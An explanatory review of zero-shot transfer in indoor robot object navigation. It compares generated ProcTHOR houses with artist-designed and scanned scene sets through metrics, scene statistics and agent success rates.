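# Zero-shot transfer from synthetic indoor simulators to scanned and artist-designed scenes

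## Indoor agents, indoor scenes and the zero-shot test

In research on indoor robots, zero-shot transfer means testing an agent in a set of scenes that was not used in its training. The agent is a program that steers a real or simulated robot using its camera images, and a scene is a 3D model of a room, flat or house. Researchers train agents in simulation because learning takes many millions of steps, which would take a physical robot years. This training requires many simulated homes. Artists can model them by hand and camera crews can scan real buildings, but both methods are slow, and scanning usually produces a static model whose drawers do not open. A program can generate thousands of houses in an hour, and since 2022 many agents have trained in such houses. These agents tend to do badly in scans of real homes, and less badly in scenes modelled by artists. Most of the evidence on why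 comes from a single task, finding an object of a named kind.

### Finding a named object

The task is called object navigation, or ObjectNav. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) distinguished it from navigating to a point or to a type of room. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) then settled many of the details that researchers had been handling differently.

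An episode starts with the agent at a random spot, facing a random direction, in a building it has never seen and has no map of. It is given one goal word, such as "bed". At every step it receives a colour picture from the robot's camera (some versions add a depth image or a position sensor) and chooses one of six actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 30 degrees, tilt the camera up or down by 30 degrees, or stop. The simulator carries out the action and draws the next picture. A forward move fails if a wall or a chair is in the way. The episode ends when the agent stops, or after 500 steps in the usual set-up.

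Anderson and colleagues insisted on an explicit stop action because an agent that merely stumbles on its goal has not shown that it can recognise it. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), who created the house generator ProcTHOR, count an episode as a success only if the agent has chosen to stop, an object of the right kind is within 1 m of the camera, and that object is visible in the final camera image. An agent looking for a bed therefore fails if it stops 80 cm from one that is behind a wall. If the house has several beds, any of them counts.

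Much of the difficulty lies in the search. In *RoboTHOR* (Deitke, Han and colleagues, 2020), people did the task in simulated apartments, and the median person needed 49.5 steps where the shortest path took 22, even though they knew what the objects looked like and roughly where to expect them.

### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of episodes that end in success. It ignores how long the agent took, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a second measure, success weighted by path length, or SPL. Over $N$ episodes,

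$$\text{success rate} = \frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_N}{N}, \qquad \text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 e_1 + S_2 e_2 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the nearest object of the right kind, and $p_i$ is the length of the path that the agent took. The ratio $e_i$ is the efficiency of the route: 1 for a shortest path, and less the longer the detour.

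Suppose an agent runs three episodes. In the first, it succeeds after travelling 8 m when the shortest path was 5 m, so it scores 5/8 = 0.625. In the second, it succeeds along the shortest path of 4 m and scores 1. In the third, it stops beside the wrong object and scores 0. Its success rate is 2/3, or 66.7%, and its SPL is (0.625 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.54. Some papers multiply SPL by 100 and would report 54.

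The two measures are still standard, for instance in *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), but Batra and colleagues list several quirks of SPL that matter for transfer. An agent that crosses 30 m of house and stops a centimetre too far from the bed scores zero, the same as one that never moves. Turning on the spot does not lower the score, because SPL counts only distance. SPL also does not compare well across scene sets, because a small detour lowers the score more on a short path than on a long one. An SPL of 0.2 in large houses is therefore not equivalent to 0.2 in small apartments, and it is safer to compare two agents on the same test.

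Both measures are also noisy, since each episode either passes or fails. If an agent's true success rate is 10%, the rate measured over 1,000 independent episodes will typically differ from it by about one percentage point. A difference between scores of 9% and 10% may therefore be noise.

### How the agent decides and learns

The policy is the learned function that turns what the agent has seen into its next action. In the ProcTHOR agent, it starts with a frozen visual encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web and which stays unchanged while the policy learns. CLIP turns each picture into a grid of numbers. Further layers combine the grid with codes for the goal word and the previous action. The agent has no explicit map, but a recurrent layer carries a memory of 512 numbers from one step to the next. The policy then outputs a probability for each of six actions,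 and the agent draws its next move from them.

Deitke and colleagues trained this policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The agent earns 10 points for success and loses 0.01 for every step. It also earns a point for each metre it gets closer to the goal than it has been so far. A forward move of 0.25 m straight towards the nearest bed earns 0.24, and a move away from it loses 0.01. The reward uses straight-line distance, so an agent can earn some of it by moving up against the wrong side of a wall.

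In imitation learning, the policy learns from examples instead of a reward, choosing whatever a demonstrator chose in the same situation. This avoids much trial and error but needs someone to produce the demonstrations. It can also be combined with reinforcement learning. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes the Habitat-Web project, which collected human demonstrations through a web interface, trained an agent on them and then continued with reinforcement learning. At the time of the review, that agent had the highest success rate in the 2022 Habitat challenge, a yearly ObjectNav competition. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (Khanna, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes another kind of agent, the modular agent, which builds a map of the objects it has seen and plans routes on it.

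### Simulators and the scenes they load

Names in this field blur the distinction between simulators and scene sets. A simulator is the software that draws the camera's view, moves the robot and checks for collisions, and a scene set is a collection of 3D models that a simulator can load.

Two simulators dominate the transfer results. Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017) built *AI2-THOR* at the Allen Institute for AI with university partners. They used the Unity game engine so that an agent could open a microwave or slice a loaf as well as move around. Habitat, from Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta) and its collaborators, gives up most of that interaction to run faster. *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat* (2020) reports speeds of up to 10,000 images a second and describes how users can import new scans of their own buildings.

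ProcTHOR produces houses for AI2-THOR, and Khanna and colleagues converted them so that Habitat could load them too. The floor plans and furniture carried over, but the images came from a different renderer and used compressed textures. Agents in two papers can therefore both train on "the ProcTHOR houses" and see visibly different images.

There are three kinds of scene sets. Generated scenes are assembled by a program from rules, random choices or a generative model. Most transfer experiments use the generated set ProcTHOR-10K, which contains 10,000 houses of one to ten rooms. Deitke and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI sampled these houses from ProcTHOR in about an hour on a workstation with four graphics cards. The generator divides an outline into rooms, connects them with doors, and fills them from a library of 1,633 assets. Each asset is a 3D model of a single object, such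 as one particular chair, and can appear in many scenes.

An artist-designed scene is one that 3D designers model and arrange by hand. Four such sets matter here:

- AI2-iTHOR has 120 single rooms, divided among kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. Artists designed them from reference photographs, and they come with the AI2-THOR simulator.
- RoboTHOR, also from the Allen Institute for AI, has 89 small apartments built from a library of 731 assets. For 14 of them the team constructed a physical copy as well, out of movable wall panels and mostly IKEA furniture in a space of 8.8 by 3.9 m, so that a real robot could attempt the same apartment.
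- ArchitecTHOR has only 10 houses, which are much larger than the rooms and apartments of the older two sets. They took professional artists about 320 hours. The ProcTHOR team made them purely for testing and provides no training houses.
- HSSD-200 has, despite its name, 211 houses. Khanna and colleagues, at Simon Fraser University, Georgia Tech, Stanford and Meta AI, prepared them from designs in the web tool Floorplanner, where estate agents had mostly been re-creating real houses. The set holds 18,656 different object models.

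A scanned scene is a 3D mesh, a surface made of small triangles, that software reconstructs from camera and depth captures of a real building. Gibson, released in 2018 by Fei Xia, Amir Zamir and others, holds scans of 572 buildings. Matterport3D (MP3D) has 90, including churches, offices and libraries as well as private homes. *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* (Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021), from Facebook AI Research and several universities, introduced the largest of the three, with 1,000 buildings.

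ObjectNav needs scans with object labels, because a mesh does not record which triangles belong to a bed, and without that information nobody can place a goal or score an episode. Labelling is laborious. For MP3D, crowd workers painted over the surface of each object and named it, and ten expert annotators then completed and checked the result, which has 50,811 labelled objects (*Matterport3D*, 2017). The part of a scan set that ObjectNav can use is therefore smaller than the full set. Batra and colleagues count only 35 Gibson homes with object labels, and Khanna and colleagues put the labelled part of HM3D at 216 buildings. That part is also called HM3DSem or HM3D-Semantics, but papers often shorten the name to HM3D, and ObjectNav results on HM3D always refer to the labelled part.

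### What changes from one set to another

An agent's training and test scenes can differ in layout, objects and appearance. Deitke and colleagues attributed the difficulty of zero-shot transfer from ProcTHOR to these three differences.

Appearance shift is a change in light, materials, textures or rendering. The same sofa against the same wall gives the policy a different image when it is rendered with a game engine's even lighting than when it is shown with a scan's smeared texture. The very specific textures of RoboTHOR's wall panels and floors are an example from a designed set.

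Layout shift is a change in the size, shape and connection of rooms, or in how furniture is arranged. An agent trained mostly in small houses may never have needed to leave one wing and go back down a corridor to try the other side.

Object-distribution shift occurs when training and test scenes differ in what objects they contain, how often those objects appear, what forms they take, or what they are near. For example, a test scene may contain a sofa shaped unlike any training sofa, or a television in a bedroom when every training television was in a living room.

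Layout shift and object-distribution shift partly overlap. Moving the television to the bedroom, for example, changes both the furniture arrangement and which objects are near televisions. In practice the two occur together, usually with a shift in appearance, since any real scene set differs from ProcTHOR-10K in all three ways. The raw score on a new set cannot show which shift lowered performance. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one and hold the others constant.

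A fourth change is unrelated to the scenes. A new test often comes with a new robot body, camera, or rule for success. The default agent in the original AI2-THOR was a capsule 1.8 m tall. Most ObjectNav work now simulates LoCoBot, a cheap wheeled robot, at a height of 0.88 m. The organisers of the RoboTHOR challenge had raised it to that height so that it could see tabletops. Sensors also vary. The ProcTHOR agent uses only colour images, while the agents of Khanna and colleagues also receive their position and heading.

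Success rules differ more subtly. The Habitat challenge accepts a stop within 0.1 m of a valid viewpoint, which is a place on the floor within 1 m of the goal object from which the robot could see it by turning or tilting its camera. The robot can therefore succeed while facing away from the object. The same stop fails under the ProcTHOR rule, which requires the object to appear in the last picture. Instruction-following navigation, a neighbouring field, usually uses a looser threshold of 3 m, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

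The target objects also differ between tests. ProcTHOR agents train on 16 types of object, and the AI2-iTHOR and ArchitecTHOR tests use all 16. The RoboTHOR test uses 12 of them, mostly small ones such as a mug or an alarm clock. The HM3D test uses six: bed, chair, sofa, toilet, plant and television. Only the plant and the television appear in both the RoboTHOR and HM3D tests, so a gap between an agent's scores on the two partly reflects the different targets.

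### Zero-shot testing and fine-tuning

Every ObjectNav test puts the agent in buildings it has not seen. Those buildings usually come from the same set as the training ones, and Batra and colleagues recommended drawing both from the same distribution. They also strongly preferred scans of real spaces to generated ones. A zero-shot test of a policy trained in generated houses deliberately departs from both recommendations. The policy trains in one scene set and is then tested in another, with its weights fixed and no training on any scene from the second set. A household robot is in a similar position on its first day in a customer's home.

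Fine-tuning continues training the same policy on scenes from the target set before testing it on held-out buildings. Unlike the zero-shot test, it measures whether practice in generated houses is a good head start. Deitke and colleagues tested their ProcTHOR agent both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. The original training ran for 423 million steps. Fine-tuning took about 2 million more on AI2-iTHOR and 29 million on RoboTHOR, after which scores on the validation scenes began to fall. For HM3D, the team took a copy of the agent saved at 220 million steps and trained it for roughly another 220 million, so about half of its experience came from scans. A fine-tuned score on HM3D is therefore fairly weak evidence of what the agent learned from the generated houses.

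"Zero-shot" rules out training on the target scenes, but it allows pretraining on real images and designing the training houses with the target in mind. CLIP had already learned from an enormous number of web images, so real-world textures were not entirely new to the ProcTHOR agent. For one of their HM3D entries, Deitke and colleagues generated a set of larger houses, sampled to resemble HM3D's more closely, and trained only on HM3D's six goal categories. They used no HM3D scenes in that training, so the result still counts as zero-shot.

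## How generated, artist-designed and scanned scenes differ

Much of the difference between scene sets can be measured without running an agent in them. Most of the numbers come from Khanna and colleagues, who compared ProcTHOR and their own HSSD with scans of real buildings and concluded that HSSD resembles the scans more closely. Their measurements mostly support this, though accounting for house size reduces some of HSSD's lead.

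### Light and colour

In ProcTHOR (Deitke et al.), a program chooses the lights and surface materials that the renderer uses to compute the colour of each pixel. Every house has one directional light, which stands in for the sun, and one point light near the ceiling in the middle of each room. Desk and floor lamps add more point lights. The view outside the windows is one of 22 skies taken from 360-degree photographs of Seattle and San Francisco, and the sky sets the colour, strength and direction of the daylight. Sixteen of the skies show midday and one shows the blue light of dusk. Walls get one of 40 paint colours or 122 textures such as brick and tile, and floors get one of 55 materials. The program makes these choices at random, and no one checks the results for dark corners or for brick that clashes with the floor.

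Deitke and colleagues credit the artist-designed AI2-iTHOR and ArchitecTHOR with high-quality shadows and lighting, which they expected to make these scenes harder for agents trained in ProcTHOR. But designers may light a room for only a few chosen views, so a moving camera can come across badly lit areas, as Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *HABI-12K*, a collection of 12,081 mostly professional interiors. They measured the brightness of six horizontal sectors around each camera position and added fill lights where a sector was too dark. None of this shows that the artist-designed scenes used in ObjectNav have the same fault, but it would matter there because the robot's camera moves through the house.

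Scanned scenes have the original lighting recorded in their textures. The software that built HM3D's meshes pasted the camera's colours onto them, so sunlight that fell on a carpet during the scan is now part of the carpet's texture. When Khanna and colleagues rendered sample views for comparison, they used shading for ProcTHOR and HSSD but not for HM3D. A highlight on a polished table in HM3D therefore stays in place as the robot passes, whereas a real highlight would slide across the surface. *The Replica Dataset* (2019) reports lighting problems throughout the sets made with Matterport scanners. Replica stores textures with a much wider range of brightness and adds surfaces that the renderer can treat as reflectors.

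### Holes, missing parts and fused objects

Scanned scenes often contain reconstruction errors. According to Khanna and colleagues, thin structures and shiny surfaces tend to be missing, so a scanned chair can lack a leg. Some objects are only partly reconstructed. Holes in walls can let an agent see a bed in a room that it should have to walk to. Textures blur where the camera was far away or captured a surface only at a slant.

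Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested scenes for missing parts. In each scene, they placed a virtual camera 1.5 m above every point of a 1 m floor grid and turned it to face four directions. They counted a view as defective if more than 5% of its pixels were completely black or had no depth value. Fewer than 5% of views were defective in 560 of HM3D's 1,000 buildings, but in only 175 of Gibson's 571. RoboTHOR, which people modelled by hand, had very few defective views.

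HM3D's lead is partly due to how its scans were selected. Fifteen volunteers rated a larger pool of scans for holes, furnishing and closed doors, and three experts then chose the final thousand from the better ones. The test also counts only missing pixels, so it doesn't detect smeared or misaligned surfaces, or a chair's missing leg if the wall behind it fills the gap.

A scan fuses objects into one continuous mesh. Yadav, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2023) explain in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* that the mesh's triangles often fail to follow the boundary between two objects, especially on flat surfaces such as table-tops. A magazine on a table may exist only as a patch of the table's texture. They therefore labelled the objects in HM3D pixel by pixel on the texture instead of on the mesh. In *HomeWorld*, Li, Ju and colleagues (2026) cite the fragmented surfaces of scans as a reason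 not to learn furniture layouts from them.

Generated and designed scenes have separate, complete objects with clean edges, but they are not always sharper than scans. Khanna and colleagues shrank every texture in HSSD and in their converted ProcTHOR houses to at most 256 pixels a side so that the scenes would run fast in Habitat.

### The distance between two sets of images

Two measures quantify the overall difference in appearance. Both first use Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, to turn each image into a long list of numbers called features. Images with similar content and texture tend to get similar features.

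The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, treats the features of each image set as a cloud of points and compares the centres and spreads of the two clouds:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary, individually and together, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With one feature per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, averages of 3 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 4 + 1 = 5. Two identical sets score 0, and the score has no upper limit.

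The kernel inception distance, or KID, compares images in pairs. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that gives a high value for two similar feature lists and a low one for two dissimilar lists. For image sets $A$ and $B$ it computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(A,A) + \overline{k}(B,B) - 2\,\overline{k}(A,B)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity of two different images from the same set, and the last uses the average similarity of an image from $A$ and one from $B$. If these averages are 0.7 within $A$, 0.6 within $B$ and 0.55 across the two, the result is 0.7 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.2. If the sets were indistinguishable, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be about 0. The kernel in KID is $(1 + x\cdot y/d)^3$, where $x$ and $y$ are two feature lists of length $d$. Papers usually multiply the score by 1,000.

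Khanna and colleagues rendered images of ProcTHOR and HSSD in Habitat and measured their distance from images of HM3D. They used two other scan sets for comparison.

| Images from | FID to HM3D | KID to HM3D (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR (generated) | 88.5 | 78.0 |
| HSSD (artist-designed) | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| MP3D (scanned) | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| Gibson (scanned) | 18.4 | 12.8 |

HSSD's score is about a third of the way from ProcTHOR's to Gibson's. HSSD also scores better than ProcTHOR, by similar margins, when MP3D or Gibson is the reference. So HSSD resembles scanned scenes more than ProcTHOR does, but much less than one scanned dataset resembles another.

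These FID scores reflect both the scenes and the renderer, as Khanna and colleagues point out. Habitat's renderer is simple and fast, and a better one might bring both designed and generated houses closer to the scans without any change to the scenes. The score of 88.5 also applies only to Habitat's version of ProcTHOR, not to the Unity images on which Deitke and colleagues trained their agent. FID also partly measures how rooms are furnished, because Inception learned to recognise objects and its features would differ between a bare room and a crowded one even under identical light.

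Images rendered from scans also differ from photographs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared such images with photographs of the Gibson and MP3D buildings. The FID between the two sets of photographs was 11.2, while the FID between images rendered from the MP3D scans and photographs of the same buildings was 24.4. Scanning and rendering the buildings therefore changed the images more than switching to a different collection of buildings did. HM3D scored 20.5 against both sets of photographs. Scans are much closer to reality than RoboTHOR, which scored 157.6 against the Gibson photographs, but an agent that does well in HM3D has handled homes with scanning flaws, which differ a little from real homes.

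### Size, complexity and clutter

Khanna and colleagues also measured the houses. Navigable area is the floor space a robot can reach. Navigation complexity is the highest ratio of the shortest walkable route to the straight-line distance between any two points in the house at least 1 m apart. Clutter is the area of the surfaces within half a metre of the navigable floor, including furniture and interior walls, divided by the navigable area. The table gives averages per scene. Objects per square metre is the number of objects divided by the area.

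| Scene set | Navigable area (m²) | Complexity | Clutter | Objects | Objects per m² | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | 67.4 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 74.7 | 1.1 | 40.5 |
| AI2-iTHOR | 17.1 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 46.2 | 2.7 | 28.2 |
| RoboTHOR | 25.9 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 38.4 | 1.5 | 28.8 |
| HSSD | 252.2 | 13.7 | 5.9 | 329.7 | 1.3 | 61.5 |
| HM3D, labelled part | 114.4 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 327.5 | 2.9 | 103.9 |
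| MP3D | 328.4 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 565.0 | 1.7 | 95.5 |

On average, ProcTHOR houses are a little over half the size of HM3D buildings and HSSD houses are 2.2 times as large, so ProcTHOR is the closer match by mean size. Khanna and colleagues prefer HSSD because its houses, like the scans, vary widely in size, whereas most ProcTHOR houses are similarly small. Some HSSD models include gardens and balconies, which may account for part of their larger average size. The team kept its ObjectNav episodes indoors.

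The HM3D average also combines the floors of multi-storey buildings. The full set of 1,000 buildings has about 1,920 floors and 112,500 m² of navigable space, or roughly 59 m² a floor, which is slightly less than the average ProcTHOR house. ProcTHOR houses all have one floor, so an agent trained in them is used to floors of about the right size but has never been in a building with more than one.

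ProcTHOR and HM3D have similar complexity scores (10.0 and 9.7). The measure uses only the pair of points with the highest ratio of walking distance to straight-line distance, so one long partition can determine a house's score. If two points are 1 m apart on either side of a wall and the walk around it is 10 m, the house's complexity is at least 10, regardless of the rest of the layout.

The clutter score is even harder to interpret because it includes walls. An empty 2 by 2 m room has 8 m of wall around 4 m² of floor, and an empty 6 by 6 m room has 24 m around 36 m², so the small room has three times as much wall per square metre of floor. This helps to explain why AI2-iTHOR, a set of single rooms, has by far the highest clutter score. It also means that the score alone cannot show that HSSD's rooms are more crowded than HM3D's.

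Both measures also depend on how a team implements them. Khanna and colleagues used the definitions from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and both teams applied them to 75 RoboTHOR apartments, but their results differed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found a complexity of 2.06, a clutter score of 8.2 and about 750 m² of navigable floor in total. Khanna and colleagues found a complexity of 8.1, a clutter score of 5.8 and about 1,900 m² of floor. It is therefore reasonable to compare rows within one table, but not figures from two papers.

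HSSD floor plans have corridors and walls that do not meet at right angles. ProcTHOR, which cuts its floor plans out of rectangles, mostly lacks both. Khanna and colleagues generated episodes in each set and found that many ProcTHOR episodes had a short distance from start to goal, because many of its houses have only one to three rooms. Distances in HSSD and HM3D were longer and similar to each other.

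### Objects and their copies

The average HSSD scene contains 329.7 objects and the average HM3D scene 327.5, against 74.7 for ProcTHOR. But HSSD houses are more than twice as large as HM3D's, so they have only 1.3 objects per square metre, close to ProcTHOR's 1.1 and less than half of HM3D's 2.9.

Object counts for scans depend on the annotators. Yadav and colleagues report about 661 labelled items per HM3D scene. Removing walls, doors, other parts of the building and items marked as unknown leaves about 500, still about 50% more than Khanna and colleagues count. MP3D's labels often treat the things on a nightstand as part of the nightstand, so its 1.7 objects per square metre is probably too low. Category counts also depend on the annotators. HM3D's labelled scenes have 1,533 categories in total, against 466 in HSSD and 95 in ProcTHOR, but HM3D's annotators chose their own names for things,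 and many are synonyms.

A firmer contrast is the number of distinct assets. Khanna and colleagues count 1,547 in ProcTHOR, excluding parts of the building, and 18,656 in HSSD. ProcTHOR, with about 12,000 houses, uses each asset roughly 580 times on average, while HSSD uses each one fewer than four times. In a scan, practically every object is a distinct model. Yadav and colleagues object that reuse fills synthetic scenes with perfect copies. Wu and colleagues add that a small library can be recombined into any number of layouts, but the shapes and styles still repeat.

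The library also has far fewer toilets than chairs, because Deitke and colleagues reasoned that toilets vary less. The toilet is one of the six goals in HM3D, so an agent may search real bathrooms after seeing only a handful of toilet shapes in training, each thousands of times.

Artist-designed sets differ in how much they share ProcTHOR's object models. AI2-iTHOR uses the same models, and most of the furniture in ArchitecTHOR also comes from ProcTHOR's library, although artists built its countertops, showers and many of its cabinets specially. An agent trained in ProcTHOR and tested in ArchitecTHOR therefore sees new rooms and lighting but mostly familiar kinds of object. HSSD has its own models, most of which match particular brands of real furniture.

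### Which objects stand together

A robot can use one object to help find another, as people do when they look for a cushion near a sofa. Khanna and colleagues tested whether such clues carry over from one scene set to another. They chose 28 categories that occur in ProcTHOR, HSSD and HM3D, from beds to toasters, and counted two objects as co-occurring if their centres were less than 1 m apart. Each scene set has its own ranking of the 378 possible pairs of different categories, from most to least common.

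Spearman's rank correlation compares two such rankings. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ pairs and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_n^2)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. Here is a small example with invented counts:

| Pair | Count in scans (rank) | Count in generated houses (rank) | Squared difference |
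|---|---|---|---|
| cushion and couch | 90 (1) | 30 (3) | 4 |
| book and shelves | 70 (2) | 50 (2) | 0 |
| chair and table | 40 (3) | 80 (1) | 4 |
| vase and table | 10 (4) | 5 (4) | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The most common pair in the scans ranks only third in the generated houses, and vice versa.

HSSD reaches about that level. Its correlation with HM3D is 0.219, compared with 0.083 for ProcTHOR. With MP3D, the correlations are 0.103 and 0.017. If the 378 pairs were independent, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would, by chance, typically differ from 0 by about 0.05. The pairs overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that ProcTHOR's ranking is barely related to that of real homes, while HSSD's is clearly but weakly related. ProcTHOR's correlation is this low even though its generator has rules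 that place chairs at tables and pillows on beds. This fits the complaint of Li and colleagues, who built a rival generator, that hand-written rules give repetitive layouts and a biased mix of objects.

Khanna and colleagues also grouped object categories that tend to appear together into clusters and compared the clusters across datasets. The score for two clusters is the number of categories they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, a cluster of fridge, sink and toaster and another of sink, toaster and plate share two of four categories, so they score 0.5. The average score against HM3D was 0.40 for HSSD and 0.14 for ProcTHOR. HSSD's lead looks larger on this measure, but the score depends on where one draws the boundaries between clusters.

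The 1 m rule gives odd results for large furniture. If a nightstand 0.5 m wide stands beside a double bed 1.6 m wide, a lamp in the middle of the nightstand is 1.05 m to the side of the bed's centre, so the bed and lamp do not count as co-occurring. A sofa and the television opposite it do not count either. The rule works best for small objects on shelves and worktops, and only some of those help in finding a bed or a sofa.

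### A distance between furniture layouts

*SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) proposes a newer measure for larger furniture, the layout distribution discrepancy, which applies the MMD formula to descriptions of rooms instead of images. Each description centres on an anchor, the piece of furniture that gives the room its purpose (the bed in a bedroom, the table in a dining room or living room). It records how many of certain other pieces there are (storage and tables around a bed, chairs around a dining table, sofas and chairs around a living-room table), how far they are from the anchor, and how they spread around it. Rotating the whole room does not change the description.

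The kernel is $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the descriptions of two rooms. It equals 1 for identical rooms and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. The constant $\sigma$ is the typical distance between two real rooms, so the scale is the same for every generator. Liu and colleagues averaged the results for the three room types. Their reference collections of real rooms were Matterport3D and Scan2CAD, which matches furniture models to scans of rooms.

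The SceneBloom paper scores four generators, including its own. In Holodeck, a language model proposes furniture and placement rules, which a solver uses to arrange the scene. SceneWeaver and SAGE each use a language-model agent that revises a scene step by step. SceneBloom takes its arrangements from generated images of furniture.

| Rooms from | Distance to Matterport3D | Distance to Scan2CAD |
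|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 0.251 | 0.234 |
| SAGE | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| SceneWeaver | 0.201 | 0.180 |
| SceneBloom | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| Real rooms kept aside | −0.001 | 0.014 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows how real rooms score. Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew ten real rooms from buildings that don't appear in the rest of the reference set and scored them in the same way. The medians over 200 draws are close to 0 (the estimate can dip slightly below it). Even the best generator scores far from 0.

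The ranking among the generators is less certain, partly because each contributed only ten rooms of each type. SceneBloom also came first with two alternative kernels, but its planner receives example rooms before it starts. The examples included none of the reference rooms, so there was no data leakage. Without the examples, SceneBloom's distance to Scan2CAD rose from 0.134 to 0.217, which is worse than SceneWeaver's. ProcTHOR and HSSD were not scored, so these results cannot extend the comparison in the earlier tables.

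Because the descriptions contain only categories and positions, a dining room whose chairs all face away from the table gets the same score as one whose chairs face it. Liu and colleagues saw chairs wrongly turned away from the table in rooms from Holodeck and SceneWeaver. The measure also leaves out kitchens and bathrooms, as well as walls, doors and object sizes.

### Differences that none of these numbers measure

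Several differences that could matter a great deal to a searching robot are not measured here. One is the appearance of the goal objects, since an agent has to recognise a sofa before it can stop beside it. The counts give the number of assets in a set, and FID compares whole images, but neither measures how much ProcTHOR's sofas differ from HM3D's in shape or fabric.

The co-occurrence test and the layout distance can also miss which room an object belongs in. The co-occurrence result barely changes when a television moves from the living room to the bedroom, because a bed and a television are rarely within 1 m of each other. The layout distance does not include televisions. Yet an agent can use this kind of regularity to decide which door to try first.

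Two houses of equal area and complexity can also differ greatly in how often a goal is visible from the doorway. Liu and colleagues remark that walls and furniture often hide the goal in real multi-room homes, while their own single rooms leave more of it visible.

Doors also differ across the scene sets. Khanna and colleagues removed the interior doors from HSSD and fixed those in ProcTHOR open for ObjectNav. In a scan, doors stay as they were during capture, so a closed door permanently blocks access to whatever is behind it.

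## How far a ProcTHOR-trained agent falls in other scenes

Most later work tries to explain or improve on a 2022 experiment by Deitke and colleagues. They trained an agent on colour images alone in the 10,000 houses of ProcTHOR-10K, then tested it zero-shot in three artist-designed scene sets and one scanned set. Its success rate in finding its goal ranged from 75.7% down to 9.0% across the four sets. For comparison, a closely related agent trained by Khanna and colleagues succeeded 80.7% of the time in unseen ProcTHOR houses.

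The table gives success rates, with SPL in brackets.

| Test set | Comparison agent | ProcTHOR agent, zero-shot | ProcTHOR agent, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR | 68.4% (0.516) | 75.7% (0.644) | 77.5% (0.621) |
| RoboTHOR | 47.0% (0.200) | 55.0% (0.237) | 65.2% (0.288) |
| ArchitecTHOR | 18.5% (0.118) | 31.4% (0.195) | no training houses |
| HM3D | 54.0% (0.270) | 9.0% (0.055) | 53.0% (0.270) |

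On AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR, the ProcTHOR agent beat EmbCLIP, an earlier agent of the same basic design, by seven or eight points. The ProcTHOR agent had seen no rooms from either set, whereas EmbCLIP had trained on scenes from the set being tested. Deitke and colleagues attribute this to agents overfitting when they train in few scenes, and RoboTHOR has only 60 apartments for training.

On ArchitecTHOR, the team's baseline was the EmbCLIP agent trained in AI2-iTHOR. This is a weak baseline because that agent had trained only in single rooms.

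On HM3D, the ProcTHOR agent found its goal in about one episode in eleven. FusionNav and MLNLC, two rival entries in the 2022 Habitat challenge, succeeded in more than half of episodes, with MLNLC reaching 52.0%.

A raw score depends on both how hard the test is for any agent and how much this agent loses because the scenes are new to it. Fine-tuning raised the score by 1.8 points on AI2-iTHOR, 10.2 on RoboTHOR and 44.0 on HM3D, which gives a rough estimate of that loss. The estimate is rough because the team also cut the goal list for RoboTHOR and HM3D to the categories in the test, so the fine-tuned agent had fewer kinds of object to tell apart.

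Pretraining on the generated houses also raised the fine-tuned scores by different amounts. On RoboTHOR, the fine-tuned agent beat EmbCLIP by 18 points, although both had trained on the same apartments. On HM3D, pretraining may not have helped. Khanna and colleagues' ProcTHOR agent reached 48.3% after fine-tuning on scans, and an agent of the same design trained only on scans reached 48.1%.

### Two manipulation tasks

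Deitke and colleagues also tested two tasks that involve moving objects. Both tests used AI2-iTHOR rooms, where navigation had transferred best, but only one task transferred well.

In ArmPointNav, a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a point given as 3D coordinates. A policy trained for 100 million frames in 7,000 ProcTHOR houses completed 37.9% of 528 test tasks in 20 rooms zero-shot, against 29.2% for a similar model trained in AI2-iTHOR. The two models picked up the object about equally often (74.8% and 73.4%), so nearly all of the gain came from carrying it to the right place. Further training in AI2-iTHOR rooms did not improve on the zero-shot score.

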